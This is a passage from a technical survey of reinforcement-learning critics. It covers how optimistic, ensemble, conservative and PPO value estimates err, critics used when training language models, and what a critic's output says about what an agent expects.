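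Optimistic Actor-Critic, or OAC, deals with this by keeping the high values out of the training targets. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, built it on SAC, whose actor is trained on the lower of two critics' estimates. They argue that if the lower estimate has a false peak at some action, the actor can concentrate its choices there and rarely try the more distant actions that would reveal the mistake. They call this pessimistic underexploration and show an example from one state of a SAC agent learning to control Ant.

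OAC measures uncertainty by the disagreement between the two critics:

$$\mu_Q = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}, \qquad \sigma_Q = \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}, \qquad Q_{\text{UB}} = \mu_Q + \beta_{\text{UB}}\,\sigma_Q$$

If the critics estimate an action at 10 and 14, the mean is 12 and half the difference is 2. TD3's minimum is the mean minus one half-difference, or 10. With the settings that Ciosek and colleagues chose by tuning, OAC computes three values from these two estimates:

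| Purpose | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions to explore | 12 + 4.66 × 2 | 21.3 |
| Next-state value in the critics' targets | 12 − 1 × 2 | 10 |
| Training the actor | 12 − 3.65 × 2 | 4.7 |

The agent therefore has both a high and a low value estimate for the same action. The high estimate exceeds both critics' estimates and affects the critics only through the data that exploration adds to the replay buffer.

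To explore, OAC shifts the average action of the actor's policy in the direction in which Q_UB rises fastest. A limit on how far the exploration policy may differ from the actor's policy sets the size of the shift. With a single action dimension, the tuned shift is 6.86 times the policy's standard deviation. Since the size is fixed, only the direction of Q_UB's slope affects the shift, and adding 100 to both critics would leave that direction unchanged.

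The exploration policy and the actor can move in opposite directions. Suppose that, for each unit the action moves to the right, the lower critic's estimate falls by 2 and the higher critic's rises by 1. The mean falls by 0.5, but the half-difference grows by 1.5. The exploratory value then rises by 4.66 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 6.5, so the agent explores to the right. The value used to train the actor falls by 0.5 + 3.65 × 1.5 = 6.0, so the actor learns to go left. Ordinary SAC would explore both sides equally, including the side where recent policies have probably already collected data.

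Ciosek and colleagues compared OAC with SAC, TD3 and DDPG on five simulated robots. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant, reached the best final performance on Hopper, and matched SAC on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah results varied too much to rank the methods. The clearest gain was on Humanoid, which they had not used for tuning. With four training updates per environment step, OAC's average return was 5,033 (90% confidence interval ±147) and SAC's was 4,586 (±117). OAC also used a slightly different update rate for its target networks in this test.

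They then replaced the high value with a low one but kept the shift in the exploration policy. Performance fell on Humanoid but changed little or not at all on the other robots, so optimism itself contributed little on those tasks. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) warns that OAC can also explore too aggressively.

If both critics estimate an untried action at 12, the half-difference is zero and OAC adds no bonus, even if both are wrong.

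### Bootstrapped ensembles

An agent can also explore by choosing one plausible critic at random and acting as if it were right. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) trains a network with ten output layers, or heads, each with its own target network and its own estimates of all the action values. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random, and until the episode ends it takes the actions with the highest values under that head. This is based on Thompson sampling, an old method that chooses actions according to a random draw from the agent's beliefs.

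Each head is a sample rather than an upper bound, so its estimate for an untried action may be too high or too low. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5, and three of the ten heads have estimates above 5 for an untried action. The agent then tries it in about 30% of episodes. If the action turns out badly, those estimates fall and the agent stops trying it. If all ten estimates had started below 5, the agent might never have tried the action, so the heads' estimates have to stay spread out.

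Keeping the same head for a whole episode is essential when a reward is many steps away. If one head in ten prefers going right at all 20 steps, the agent goes all the way right in a tenth of its episodes. If the agent picked a new head at every step, the chance of going all the way right would be 1 in 10²⁰.

Osband and colleagues tested this on chains with a large reward at the far end. For any method that explores only one step at a time, the expected number of episodes needed is at least 99 + 2^(N−11) for a chain of N states. This is 611 episodes for 20 states and more than 500,000 for 30. The only tested variant that scaled well to long chains used the same head for the whole episode. Following the majority vote of the heads didn't work, and neither did picking a new head at every step.

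On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN, and its final scores were higher in most games. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the first key after 20 million frames, whereas DQN hadn't found any reward after 200 million. However, bootstrapped DQN failed to learn properly from the experience. All ten heads trained on the same data, so their diversity came mainly from their random starting parameters. That was enough in these tests, but the researchers warn that it won't be in every task.

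Several samples can also be combined into an approximate upper bound. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the maximum over several randomly perturbed critics instead of adding an explicit bonus. Taking the maximum raises the estimate, as in maximization bias, but here the maximum is over different estimates of one action's value, so the increase is largest where the estimates disagree most.

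### Adjusting optimism during training

The best amount of optimism depends on the task. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) trained two versions of one agent that differed only in how they combined two critics. The optimistic version did better than the pessimistic one on HalfCheetah but worse on Hopper.

Their algorithm, TOP, chooses between the two settings at the start of each episode. Each critic predicts quantiles of the return, and TOP replaces each pair of quantiles with their mean plus β times a measure of their difference, where β is 0 or −1. For quantiles of 10 and 14, the result is 12 with β = 0 and about 9.2 with β = −1. TOP gradually favors the setting whose episodes increased reward more relative to the previous episode.

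The optimistic setting is thus just the mean of the critics. Moskovitz and colleagues call it optimistic because the mean already tends to be too high. TOP also uses the result in the critics' targets, so it explores using accidental overestimation, whereas OAC adds a separate exploration bonus.

The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps. The second column is TD3 with quantile critics but no switching.

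| Task | TD3 | TD3 with quantiles | SAC | OAC | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,315 | 5,349 | 5,899 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 10,815 | 11,723 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 2,237 | 2,896 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,560 | 4,984 | 4,786 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 3,421 | 4,761 | 6,336 |

TOP had the highest average on all five tasks. On Ant, though, about two thirds of its gain over TD3 came from the quantile critics. OAC had almost no advantage over SAC on Humanoid in these runs, which used each algorithm's default settings. TOP's preferred setting on Ant became more pessimistic until about halfway through training and then more optimistic.

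*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes TOP for receiving only one signal per episode. On Walker and Ant, a moderate amount of pessimism worked well, but TOP's switching method failed to find it because an immediate improvement in episode reward was a poor indicator of how efficiently the agent was learning. The paper instead adjusts the amount of pessimism after every update, based on the critic's estimated current bias. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) goes further and learns separate settings for the critics' targets and for the actor.

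Actor size may affect how much optimism an agent needs. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* compared critics on the same validation data and found that those trained with smaller actors gave lower values. The smaller actors also chose less varied actions and collected poorer data. These results are consistent with pessimistic underexploration, but a weaker policy also has a lower true value, so low value estimates alone don't prove underestimation.

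Researchers still disagree about whether optimism belongs in the training target. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a value and a bonus separately and chooses actions by their sum. On Deep Sea, a grid task that requires a long sequence of correct moves, the method generally did better when its value targets left out the bonus. Two other bonus methods, ACB and RND, outperformed it when their targets followed the optimistic policy but failed when their targets left out the bonus. When a method adds a novelty reward to the task's reward, its critic no longer estimates the task's return alone.

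When actions can be dangerous, optimism about cost means using a low estimate. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores with a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. Suppose two critics estimate an action's cost at 4 and 8, and the limit is 5. The action is over the limit using the mean of 6, but within it using the optimistic estimate of 4 (the mean minus half the difference). A cautious safety critic would use 8. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) extends OAC to tasks with cost limits, using an exploration policy designed to restrict visits to unsafe regions so that cost stays below the limit during learning.

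## Value networks in PPO, including those for language models

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) avoids two of the main sources of critic error because its critic's targets contain no maximum over actions and its data come from the current policy or a version only a few updates older. The critic can still have large errors.

### A baseline for the policy's updates

PPO is a policy-gradient method. It runs the policy, then adjusts the policy network to make actions with good results more likely. The critic, usually called a value network in PPO, estimates V(s). Before each update, PPO subtracts this estimate from the return as a baseline. The difference estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The agent samples actions from the policy network alone, so deleting the value network after training would not change its behavior.

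Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the first returns 11 and the second returns 9. The policy has one parameter, and raising it makes the first action more likely. The update is the return minus the baseline, multiplied by 0.5 after the first action and by −0.5 after the second.

| Baseline | Update after first action | Update after second action | Average | Standard deviation |
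|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 (true value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average update is the same for any baseline, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action. An exact baseline removes all the noise in this example, and one that is 50% too low still removes half of it. An inaccurate value network can therefore still be useful.

### Generalized advantage estimation

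Full returns are noisy, so PPO usually replaces part of the return with the critic's later estimates. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, controls how much it replaces with a number λ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here δ is the TD error at each step. Suppose γ = 1, the critic outputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 in three successive states, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1. The TD errors are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.8. The advantage of the first action is 0.1 with λ = 0, 0.39 with λ = 0.9 and 0.5 with λ = 1. At λ = 1 the later estimates cancel, leaving the return minus V(s). *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that an inaccurate critic then makes the policy's updates noisier but doesn't bias them. With a lower λ, the updates are usually less noisy, but errors in the later estimates can bias them.

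The critic's own training target is its old estimate plus the GAE advantage, so below λ = 1 the critic still bootstraps.

### A good fit to the target and a poor fit to returns

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested value networks on the simulated robot Walker2d, using data held out from training. The networks' average relative error was small when measured against the GAE target but about 50% when measured against actual returns.

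A critic can be much closer to its training target than to the true value. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The true value is 100, but the critic outputs 50. Every TD error is 1 + 49.5 − 50 = 0.5, so the GAE advantage is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9405) = 8.4 and the target is 50 + 8.4 = 58.4. The critic is therefore 14% below its target and 50% below the true value. Repeated updates would close the gap if the policy were fixed, but in PPO the policy keeps changing.

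Ilyas and colleagues also compared the noise in the policy's updates under different baselines. A baseline fitted to returns from 5 million state-action pairs reduced the noise far more than the value network did. At the usual batch size of about 2,000 pairs, the value network seemed to reduce the noise only slightly compared with using no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned only about a tenth as much reward as those trained with the value network.

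Marchesini and Amato (2023) suspected in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* that critics get stuck in local optima, where small parameter changes no longer help. Their method periodically copies the critic, adds small random changes to half the copies and large ones to the rest, and keeps whichever version has the lowest error on a batch of past episodes. They tested it with PPO, DDPG and TD3 on five simulated robots, with 25 runs per method. The search brought the estimates closer to the returns, reduced the noise in the updates and produced better policies. The search needed no extra experience, so at least some of the original error came from poor optimization rather than a lack of data.

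### When the critic can't see the whole state

A critic can also be wrong because it lacks information. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies a case simple enough to solve exactly. An agent tries to keep a quantity *v* near 0 while a hidden quantity *z* disturbs it. The agent's penalty grows with *v*² and with the effort it uses. Its critic predicts future penalties as a weighted sum of a constant, *v* and *v*², which is the right form for the true function.

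The weight on *v*², called the curvature, sets how steeply the predicted cost rises as *v* moves away from 0. Under the best policy that uses only *v*, the true curvature was 1.11, but one-step TD learning estimated it as 16.7.

The error arises because the agent's control pulls *v* toward 0, while *z* on average supplies as much movement as the control removes. From one observation to the next, *v* therefore barely seems to shrink. The critic can't attribute this to *z*, so it learns that a large *v* will remain large and costly for a long time. If *c* is the correlation between successive observations, Gözel's formula for the learned curvature is equivalent to

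$$\text{curvature} = \frac{\text{cost per step for each unit of } v^2}{1 - \gamma c^2}$$

In the main example the numerator is about 0.186. Because *c*² is about 0.991, the denominator is about 0.011, which gives a curvature of about 17. The control alone would reduce *v*² to about 84% of its size at each step. Using 0.84 in place of *c*² gives about 1.2, close to the true curvature.

This critic takes no maximum, learns on-policy and has suitable features, but its estimates are still wrong. They are stable, yet training the actor on them leads to a worse policy. The best policy whose only input is *v* has a control cost 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. The average actor-critic update points toward a policy that reacts 15 times as strongly to *v* and raises the control cost by another 35%.

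Gözel then trained PPO on the same task. The table gives the median cost over five runs. The best policy whose only input is the current *v* would have a cost of 0.2196.

| Input to the networks | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.3175 | 0.2338 |
| Last 32 observations | 0.3165 | 0.2265 |

The past observations contain information about *z*, but adding them made little difference. Raising λ helped much more, because the estimates then relied on actual costs over a longer period. The λ needed depends on how long the hidden influence lasts. At λ = 0.97, the formulas predict an excess cost of 29.6% in the main example but 3.9% if the influence fades twice as fast.

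### How well critics value steps of reasoning

When PPO trains a language model, each action is a token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the prompt plus the answer so far. On math problems, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The true value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Researchers can estimate this probability by Monte Carlo, having the model continue the same partial answer many times.

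In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked a critic for DeepSeekMath 7B, a language model for mathematics, against values measured from 256 continuations per reasoning step. The share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of the measured value rose to 65% during training. Averages of new continuations, nine per step by default, were that close 70–90% of the time. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of an answer, where the continuations became more predictable.

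The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% accuracy expected from guessing.

The same kind of critic explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, a standard measure of how well a critic is trained, but a critic can score this high without distinguishing between steps at all. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 for every step of the easier problems and 0.05 for every step of the harder ones explains 81% of the variance.

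Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics do tend to give similar values throughout an answer, even when the chance of success changes sharply. They call this value flattening and trace it partly to the training loss. With λ = 1, every position in an answer has the same target R, the final reward. If the critic's outputs at the T positions are v₁ to v_T, with average v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

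$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

The second part penalizes any variation within the answer. For a correct answer, outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.34, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25. If enough answers passed through each state, the best estimate would still be the true value. But long answers rarely repeat, so most states have only one observed outcome.

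Neighboring states also differ by a single token, so their updates are nearly identical. Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer. This reduced the squared error in how values varied within an answer by 36% at the point 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The language models also performed better.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether a critic's estimate moved in the right direction between points in an answer. It did 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution reduced the measured chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

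One alternative critic estimates the log-odds of success by adding up a contribution from each token. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. In full training, average mathematics scores rose by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. The gain in directional accuracy may be too small to explain the whole improvement.

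### Biased starting values and fading rewards

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO shortened a 32-billion-parameter model's answers and made it worse at mathematics. The paper traced this to two problems with the critic.

The first came from starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Such a network tends to give less complete answers lower scores, so its estimates rise as an answer gets longer. If they rise by 0.01 per token, every TD error before the end is 0.01. With λ = 0.95, the advantage is about 0.2 for tokens far from the end but only 0.08 when ten such errors remain. Training therefore favors early tokens regardless of their quality, which pushes the model toward shorter answers.

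The second problem was that the final reward's weight in the critic's targets shrank with distance from the end of the answer. The discount factor was 1, so this decay came entirely from GAE. With λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, at a distance of 100 tokens, and practically zero at 1,000. The targets for early tokens then consist almost entirely of the critic's own estimates.

The solution, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its estimates settle. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets but a lower λ for the policy's advantages. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, accuracy was 5.6% with ordinary PPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO. The policy still benefited from some bootstrapping. With the critic's λ at 1, accuracy was 29.4% when the policy's λ was also 1, 41.3% when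 it was 0.95, and 41.9% when it was 0.99.

### Replacing the critic with sampled outcomes

Kazemnejad and colleagues removed the critic and estimated values from new continuations during training. Each training iteration took up to twice as long for the 7B model, but the model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time. A smaller model's iterations took up to five times as long, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about one third of the time. The methods differed only in their value estimates, so this is good evidence that the critic's errors had slowed learning.

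Continuations take longer to generate in games that last hundreds of moves. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play the number puzzle 2048 and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the model took 3–6 seconds per move. Their Monte Carlo critic plays random moves from the current position, rather than the model's moves, and averages the returns. In 2048, it can run over 1,000 of these continuations in less than three seconds. Their version of PPO estimates value as a weighted average of this mean return and the output of a learned critic.

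More random games make the average more precise, but it remains an estimate of the random policy's value. A Sokoban position can be easy for the language model and nearly hopeless for random moves. The estimate can still help if positions that are good for one policy tend to be good for the other. For a model that had already learned from search examples, reinforcement learning with the Monte Carlo critic raised the 2048 score from 3,335 to 4,504 and the average number of boxes placed in Sokoban from 0.72 to 0.94. Part of this gain came from reinforcement learning itself, but both PPO and a method without a learned critic did better with the Monte Carlo critic than without it.

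Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Every token in a correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. The original version also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO needs no value network, but it can't separate good steps from bad ones within an answer.

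GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers then largely abandoned critics to save memory, simplify training and avoid unreliable estimates. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary critic was little more accurate than the group average. On about 5,000 partial answers to mathematics problems, the average error was 0.161 for a PPO critic that hadn't seen the problems and 0.164 for the group average. Each reference value was estimated from only 20 continuations, so even a perfect critic would appear to be off by about 0.09 on average where the true value is 0.5.

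Interest in critics has since returned. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the earlier instability to how researchers updated the critic, not to the critic itself. It uses a well-pretrained, frozen critic to predict whether unfinished answers will succeed. Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer. This improved training in all four of their experiments, most of all in Sudoku, where the critic could see the completed grid. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) notes that most of the new methods keep λ at or near 1, so they use the critic mainly as a baseline.

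Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better with small batches, where noise is the main problem. Larger batches average out noise but can't remove bias from the critic's estimates. In mathematics, GRPO overtook a heavily bootstrapped version of PPO once batches reached about 1,000 answers, but a lightly bootstrapped version stayed level with GRPO even in the largest batches. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO caught up with PPO only at the largest batch size, 2,048, though the researchers trained just one model per setting.

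## When a critic's output is what the agent expects

Suppose a critic outputs 12 for an action, and someone says that the agent expects 12. This could mean any of three things:

- The forecast is accurate: if the agent takes the action and then follows its policy, its return averages about 12.
- The agent's choices depend on the number: if the output were 8, the agent might act differently.
- The network represents the outcome behind the number, such as reaching a particular coin.

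To check the forecast's accuracy, we have to compare it with actual returns, but some common comparisons miss large errors. *RLDE* (2026), which trains a PPO agent to edit documents, reports high correlation and explained variance between the critic's outputs and the returns, and cites these as confirmation that the estimates are precise. But adding 10 to every output wouldn't change the correlation, or the explained variance as PPO software usually computes it. A critic that outputs 12 where the average return is 2 could therefore score well on both measures.

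A critic can also forecast well without representing the outcome. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is a coin at the end of each level. One agent, trained on 100 levels, completed more than 99.9% of them but fewer than two thirds of new levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each training level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. The visual features behind the estimate were mostly irrelevant background objects.

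### What each type of critic estimates

The same output can mean different things depending on how the critic learned and how the agent uses it.

| Critic | What the output estimates | Usual direction of error | Does the policy follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, DQN | Return if the agent acts optimally after this action | Too high | Yes, it picks the action with the highest output |
| Double Q-learning, Double DQN | The same | Often too low with tables, often still too high with deep networks | Yes, it picks the action with the highest output |
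| Clipped (TD3, SAC) | Return of the current actor, with targets lowered by a minimum (SAC adds a bonus for varied actions) | Often too low late in training | Yes, through an actor trained to raise the output |
| Offline, without a correction | Return according to the dataset, with guesses for untried actions | Too high for actions the policy prefers but the data lack | Yes, directly or through an actor |
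| Conservative (CQL) | Return minus a penalty for departing from the data | Too low on average, but sometimes too high for common actions | Yes, directly or through an actor |
| Optimistic (upper confidence bounds, OAC) | A plausible upper limit on the return | Too high where data are scarce | Yes, when exploring |
| PPO value network | Average return of the current policy from this state | Either direction | No, training uses it only to compute updates |

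*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between DQN, which uses its values to choose actions, and PPO and TD3, which use theirs for learning. TD3's actor still depends closely on its critic, because training moves the actor toward the actions to which the critic assigns the highest values.

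Learned critics only tend to err in these directions. We can't correct a DQN's output of 12 by subtracting a typical overestimate, because the error varies from state to state.

### Whether a false expectation still counts

One could object that a false expectation is still an expectation. A driver can expect a clear road and meet a traffic jam, and the agent could likewise expect a return of 12 even if its return averages 5.

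This is a good objection when the agent acts on the error. In the offline version of the three-state chain, the agent kept going up from S2 and earned nothing because the critic's estimate for going up was falsely 1.2. If the estimate had been 0.8, the agent would have gone down and reached the reward. The agent's behavior is therefore explained by the false estimate rather than the true value of 0. The same is true of offline actors that pursue overvalued actions.

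*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed replay buffer. The agent overestimated the risk that drawing a card would eventually take it over 21, so it stopped drawing too early. It makes sense to say that the agent expected to lose by drawing, even though it was wrong.

The objection is weaker when the algorithm adds the error on purpose. Someone who leaves for the airport an hour early doesn't necessarily expect an hour's delay. Optimistic Actor-Critic computes three values for the same action: a high one for exploration, a lower one for the critics' targets and an even lower one for training the actor. All three affect what the agent does, so we can't identify the expectation by its influence on behavior.

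CQL is harder to classify because its critic outputs only one number, which already includes the penalty. Suppose it outputs 8 for an unfamiliar action whose average return is 12, and the agent picks a familiar action valued at 9. The choice is consistent with a forecast of 8, but also with a forecast of 12 and a deduction of 4 for lack of data. If the critic stored its values in a table, we could calculate the deduction and add it back. In a deep network, bootstrapping also passes back deductions from later states, and their total is usually unknown, so it is safer to call the output a cautious score than a forecast.

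The average of an ensemble can be far from every critic's output. Ten critics can average 12 because all their outputs are between 11 and 13, or because five output 2 and five output 22. In REDQ, the actor follows the average in both cases, so the 12 guides behavior even when no critic outputs anything close to it. Bootstrapped DQN uses one randomly chosen set of estimates for a whole episode, so with the same split it would never act on 12, only on 2 in some episodes and 22 in others.

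The objection is weakest for PPO, whose policy never uses the critic when it picks an action. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the policy's actions can conflict with the critic's estimates. A PPO agent was trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the far right, then tested on levels where it could walk through that wall. The critic's output was highest just before the wall. An agent that followed these estimates would have stopped there or turned back, but this one kept going right in all 114 cases.

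The area beyond the wall was new to both the policy and the critic, so the low values there may be wrong. The test still shows that the policy didn't follow them. The critic's errors can affect a PPO policy only during training, though the effects can last after training ends.

### Whether the ranking survives

A more modest claim is that the agent expects more from an action valued at 12 than from one valued at 9, even if the exact values are wrong. An error that is the same for every action doesn't change this ranking, but an uneven error can reverse it.

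In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied a deep Q-network with double Q-learning targets that played Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. In the normal game, the critic's value errors were small and roughly balanced around zero. The researchers then started the agent from positions that other agents or people had reached, and from altered boards that never occur in normal play. The critic always overestimated the value of these states, and the agent tended to earn less reward where the overestimates were larger.

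This agent therefore tends to favor unfamiliar states over familiar ones. If the critic correctly values a familiar state at 12, an unfamiliar state worth 5 would rank higher if the critic overestimated it by more than 7. Rankings are more reliable when both states are familiar and the gap between their values is larger than the measured errors.

Even a correct ranking can be misread. Towers and colleagues describe a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to reach a treasure worth 4. With γ = 0.95, going down has a value of 3.52 and going up 3.26. Both routes earn 4 in total, and going down has the higher value only because its rewards come sooner. An error of 0.27 in either estimate could reverse the order.

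### Reading visual features in CoinRun

Hilton and colleagues trained their main CoinRun agent on many randomly generated levels, and it failed only about one in 200. They interpreted its value estimate as the time-discounted probability of completing the level, with γ = 0.999. Because of the discount, an output of 90% doesn't necessarily mean a 10% risk of failure. An agent certain to finish in 100 steps has a true value of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

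To find out what the estimate depended on, the researchers used attribution, which divides the estimate among the features in a hidden layer. They increased the layer's signals from zero to their actual levels and added up each feature's effect on the estimate. Coins usually raised the estimate, and enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it.

Attribution explains why the network produced an output, whether or not the output is accurate. If the estimate is ten percentage points too high, attribution divides up the extra ten points along with the rest. The contributions can also be misleading when features occur together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of a level comes into view, which always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its estimates would be the same on ordinary levels,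 but the contributions would differ.

Langosco and colleagues tested a critic trained on another version of CoinRun by comparing its average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. In training, reaching the end of a level always brought a reward, so the critic could predict reward accurately without using the coin.

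Hilton and colleagues looked for errors in their critic at moments when the advantage estimate was unusually high or low. In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behavior.

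This search is good at finding sudden errors but not steady ones. If the value were 20 percentage points too high throughout a long level, the advantage estimates far from the end would shift by only about 0.4 points, because the errors in successive estimates nearly cancel. Comparing the values with how often and how quickly the agent finished would reveal a steady error.

The researchers also edited the network to remove the feature that detected buzzsaws, and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the share was 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them. The policy and the value estimate both use the edited layer, so this is strong evidence that the feature affects behavior, but it doesn't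 test whether the value estimate is accurate.

### Why a value doesn't identify the outcome

Yau and colleagues wanted to identify the future states that a value is based on, which they call the agent's intended outcome. They prove that Q-values alone aren't always enough to identify these states. In their example, the agent chooses between two routes, and each leads to a final reward of 2 if the agent then acts optimally. Both actions have a value of 2, so the value of the starting state doesn't show which route the agent will take.

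Their solution is to train a second table, called a belief map, alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, it stores the expected discounted number of future visits to every state and action. In the notation used for TD learning, the update is

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \eta\,[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,]$$

Here **1** counts the current visit, and *a\** is the next action with the highest Q-value. The Q-value equals the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training if both tables start at zero and each state-action pair has a fixed reward.

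The belief map contains the same errors as the critic. In the earlier example of a lucky dataset, two wins in five attempts raised an action's value from 1 to 4. The belief map would give a 40% chance of winning, which exactly matches the false value. A belief map can therefore explain a false forecast without revealing the error.

Yau and colleagues confirmed numerically that their maps matched the Q-values, and compared some maps with simulated runs of the agent. In blackjack, this comparison helped reveal the agent that was too cautious about going over 21. In a pole-balancing task, the map covered more futures than the simulation did, probably because the agent's table grouped similar positions. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and the researchers warn that the method could attribute the wrong outcome to an agent that uses one.

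Towers and colleagues instead break the value down by time. They retrained Atari agents to predict each of the next 40 rewards separately, plus the total of all later rewards. In one Space Invaders state, the network predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot an alien. The later predictions were spread over several steps, so their timing was less certain.

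The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals, and their total values were close to those of the original critics. But the original critics may have been wrong. The separate predictions also have targets that add up to the usual Q-learning target, so taking the maximum can inflate them too. To check the predictions, we would need to compare each predicted reward with the reward the agent received at that step.

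### Happiness as a TD error

In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) define an agent's happiness at each step as the TD error (the target minus the current estimate), without asking whether the agent experiences anything.

In this sense, an agent is happy when events turn out better than its value estimate predicted. If its estimates equal the true values of its policy, its happiness averages zero.

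Daswani and Leike call the value estimate subjective, so an inaccurate estimate doesn't contradict their definition. But critic errors can produce happiness that has little to do with good or bad events. Suppose every reward is −1, γ = 0.99, and the critic always outputs −200. The true value is −100. Happiness is then −1 − 198 + 200 = +1 at every step. Daswani and Leike note that very low estimates can make happiness permanently positive.

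A conservative critic can have the same effect. In the CQL example with one common and one rare action, the penalty puts the average output 1.78 below the target. An agent with that policy would have an average happiness of 1.78 in that state, entirely because of the penalty. Zero happiness doesn't show that a critic is accurate either, since it can be badly wrong even when its TD error is zero on every logged transition.

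The definition also depends on which policy the critic evaluates. If Q-learning has learned the optimal values but the agent still explores at random, the critic's forecast is correct for a policy the agent doesn't follow. Daswani and Leike prove that the agent's average happiness can't be positive in this case.

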